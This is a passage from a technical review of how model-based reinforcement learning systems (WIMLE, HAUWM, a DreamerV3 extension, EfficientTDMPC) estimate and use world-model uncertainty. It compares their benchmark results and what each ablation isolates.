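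These systems differ in many ways, so the scores don't show what better uncertainty contributed. Aghabozorgi and colleagues also replaced WIMLE's world model with a Gaussian one on the humanoid running task, keeping everything else the same, including the weighting. The Gaussian version did significantly worse, and its weights stayed fairly flat as data accumulated, while WIMLE's rose. This comparison isolates the effect of the model type but not of its uncertainty, because a model of several outcomes can also make more accurate individual predictions.

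WIMLE's models output samples, not a variance that a floor could limit. An engineer could add noise to the samples, but this would only widen each predicted outcome, not add any outcome the models had missed. A floor on σ would make the weights more similar and hide some of the confidence they represent.

### Training the spread to grow with the horizon

Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, include the prediction horizon in training. Their system, HAUWM, learns from videos that don't record which actions were taken, so many futures may be possible. An ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an additional loss encourages the variance to increase with distance. HAUWM then learns control tasks starting from this model.

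Wan and colleagues report that HAUWM significantly outperformed state-of-the-art methods on MetaWorld and RoboDesk, which simulate robot arms, and on the DeepMind Control Suite. That comparison does not separate the effect of the additional loss from the effects of the ensemble and the training on random horizons.

Variance that grows over time can still be miscalibrated, because it has to grow at the right rate. Some systems even become easier to predict further into the future. For example, it is hard to predict where a ball rolling around a bowl will be after one second, but after a minute it will probably be at the bottom.

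A model that predicts distant frames directly does not accumulate a floor's noise over many steps, so a single floor sets the same minimum variance for the next frame and for one 25 steps away. A floor high enough for the distant frame hides the difference in uncertainty between near and distant frames that HAUWM's training is meant to create, so each horizon would need its own floor.

### Exploring and filtering at the limits of the model

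In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues use disagreement among five small networks to estimate where a world model stops being reliable. They add the networks to DreamerV3, and each one predicts an encoded version of the next image. They use the variance of these predictions to give the policy a bonus for exploring situations where the networks disagree, and to identify imagined rollouts to leave out of the policy's training.

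Disagreement usually grows during a rollout, so the system keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the disagreement at each step. It flags a step if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above that step's mean, and it discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged. Separate thresholds for each step worked better than a single threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on motorway driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. After 100,000 training steps, the average results were:

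| System | Reward | Distance driven | Crash intensity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 m | 2,449 |
| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 m | 3,128 |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 476 | 502 m | 3,064 |

The new system drove farther than DreamerV3 but had a worse crash score. The longer distance may explain the worse score, because the two systems' crash scores per metre are about the same. The results therefore show better driving overall but no clear gain in safety.

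The system also averaged 608 on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, compared with 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for HarmonyDream, and it scored highest on four of five Atari games. The team chose these tasks and games because DreamerV3 did relatively poorly on them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

In CARLA, using disagreement only to guide exploration or only to filter rollouts improved on DreamerV3, and using it for both worked best. These results do not show whether the disagreement was calibrated, but a filter with relative thresholds does not require calibrated disagreement. However, its threshold rises when the model becomes less reliable everywhere, so the filter may continue to accept most rollouts.

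DreamerV3's 1% floor on its probabilities does not directly affect the five networks' disagreement. A floor on the disagreement itself could disable the filter, because if every value were below the floor, all steps would have the same score and none would exceed the threshold. The exploration bonus would also be the same everywhere.

### Pessimism in the planner

*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) lowers a planner's scores for plans whose value is uncertain. It builds on BMPC, a system that plans with a learned model and trains a policy to imitate the resulting plans. BMPC also makes new plans for states it visited earlier, to keep the policy's training examples up to date. It never carries out these new plans, so real experience may not correct the errors that gave them high scores.

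EfficientTDMPC uses four networks to predict the next state and two to estimate its long-term value. This gives eight estimates of each plan's value. When the system makes new plans for old states, it can score them with

average value − β × estimated standard error

It also averages the predicted values at depths of one to six steps when it chooses real actions, so a plan has to score well across those depths.

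EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average performance with 57% fewer environment steps on 14 HumanoidBench tasks and 28 DeepMind Control Suite tasks. In a separate test on five tasks, Evers and colleagues added only the extra prediction networks to BMPC. The average score during training rose by 10% with two networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight. This test shows the effect of the ensemble as a whole but doesn't separate out the effect of its uncertainty, because averaging several predictions also makes the value estimates more accurate.

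The test of pessimism is more direct, because it compares β = 10 with β = 0 and changes nothing else. Pessimism helped on tasks where an episode can end early, such as when a robot falls, but not on the others. On one humanoid walking task, β = 10 was the best of five values tested, and β = 30 was worse but still better than no penalty. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis on the same method, also found that larger penalties harmed learning on a dog-running task. The final system therefore applies the penalty only on tasks where episodes can end early.

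Evers and colleagues acknowledge that their standard error is too small. They divide the variance of the eight estimates by eight, as if the estimates were independent, although several share the same network. With β = 10, the penalty equals about 3.5 standard deviations of the estimates, so a large β can compensate for an error of constant size, but not for mistakes that all the networks share.

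Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions on one graphics processor, only two minutes longer than BMPC, because the team also cut the number of plans considered for old states to an eighth.

Each of the four networks predicts a single next state without a variance, so there is no variance to apply a floor to. EfficientTDMPC's planner sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.05, but only for the candidate actions. A floor on the standard error of the plans' values would have the same effect as one on MOPO's penalty, because all plans with a standard error below the floor would have the same amount subtracted from their values.
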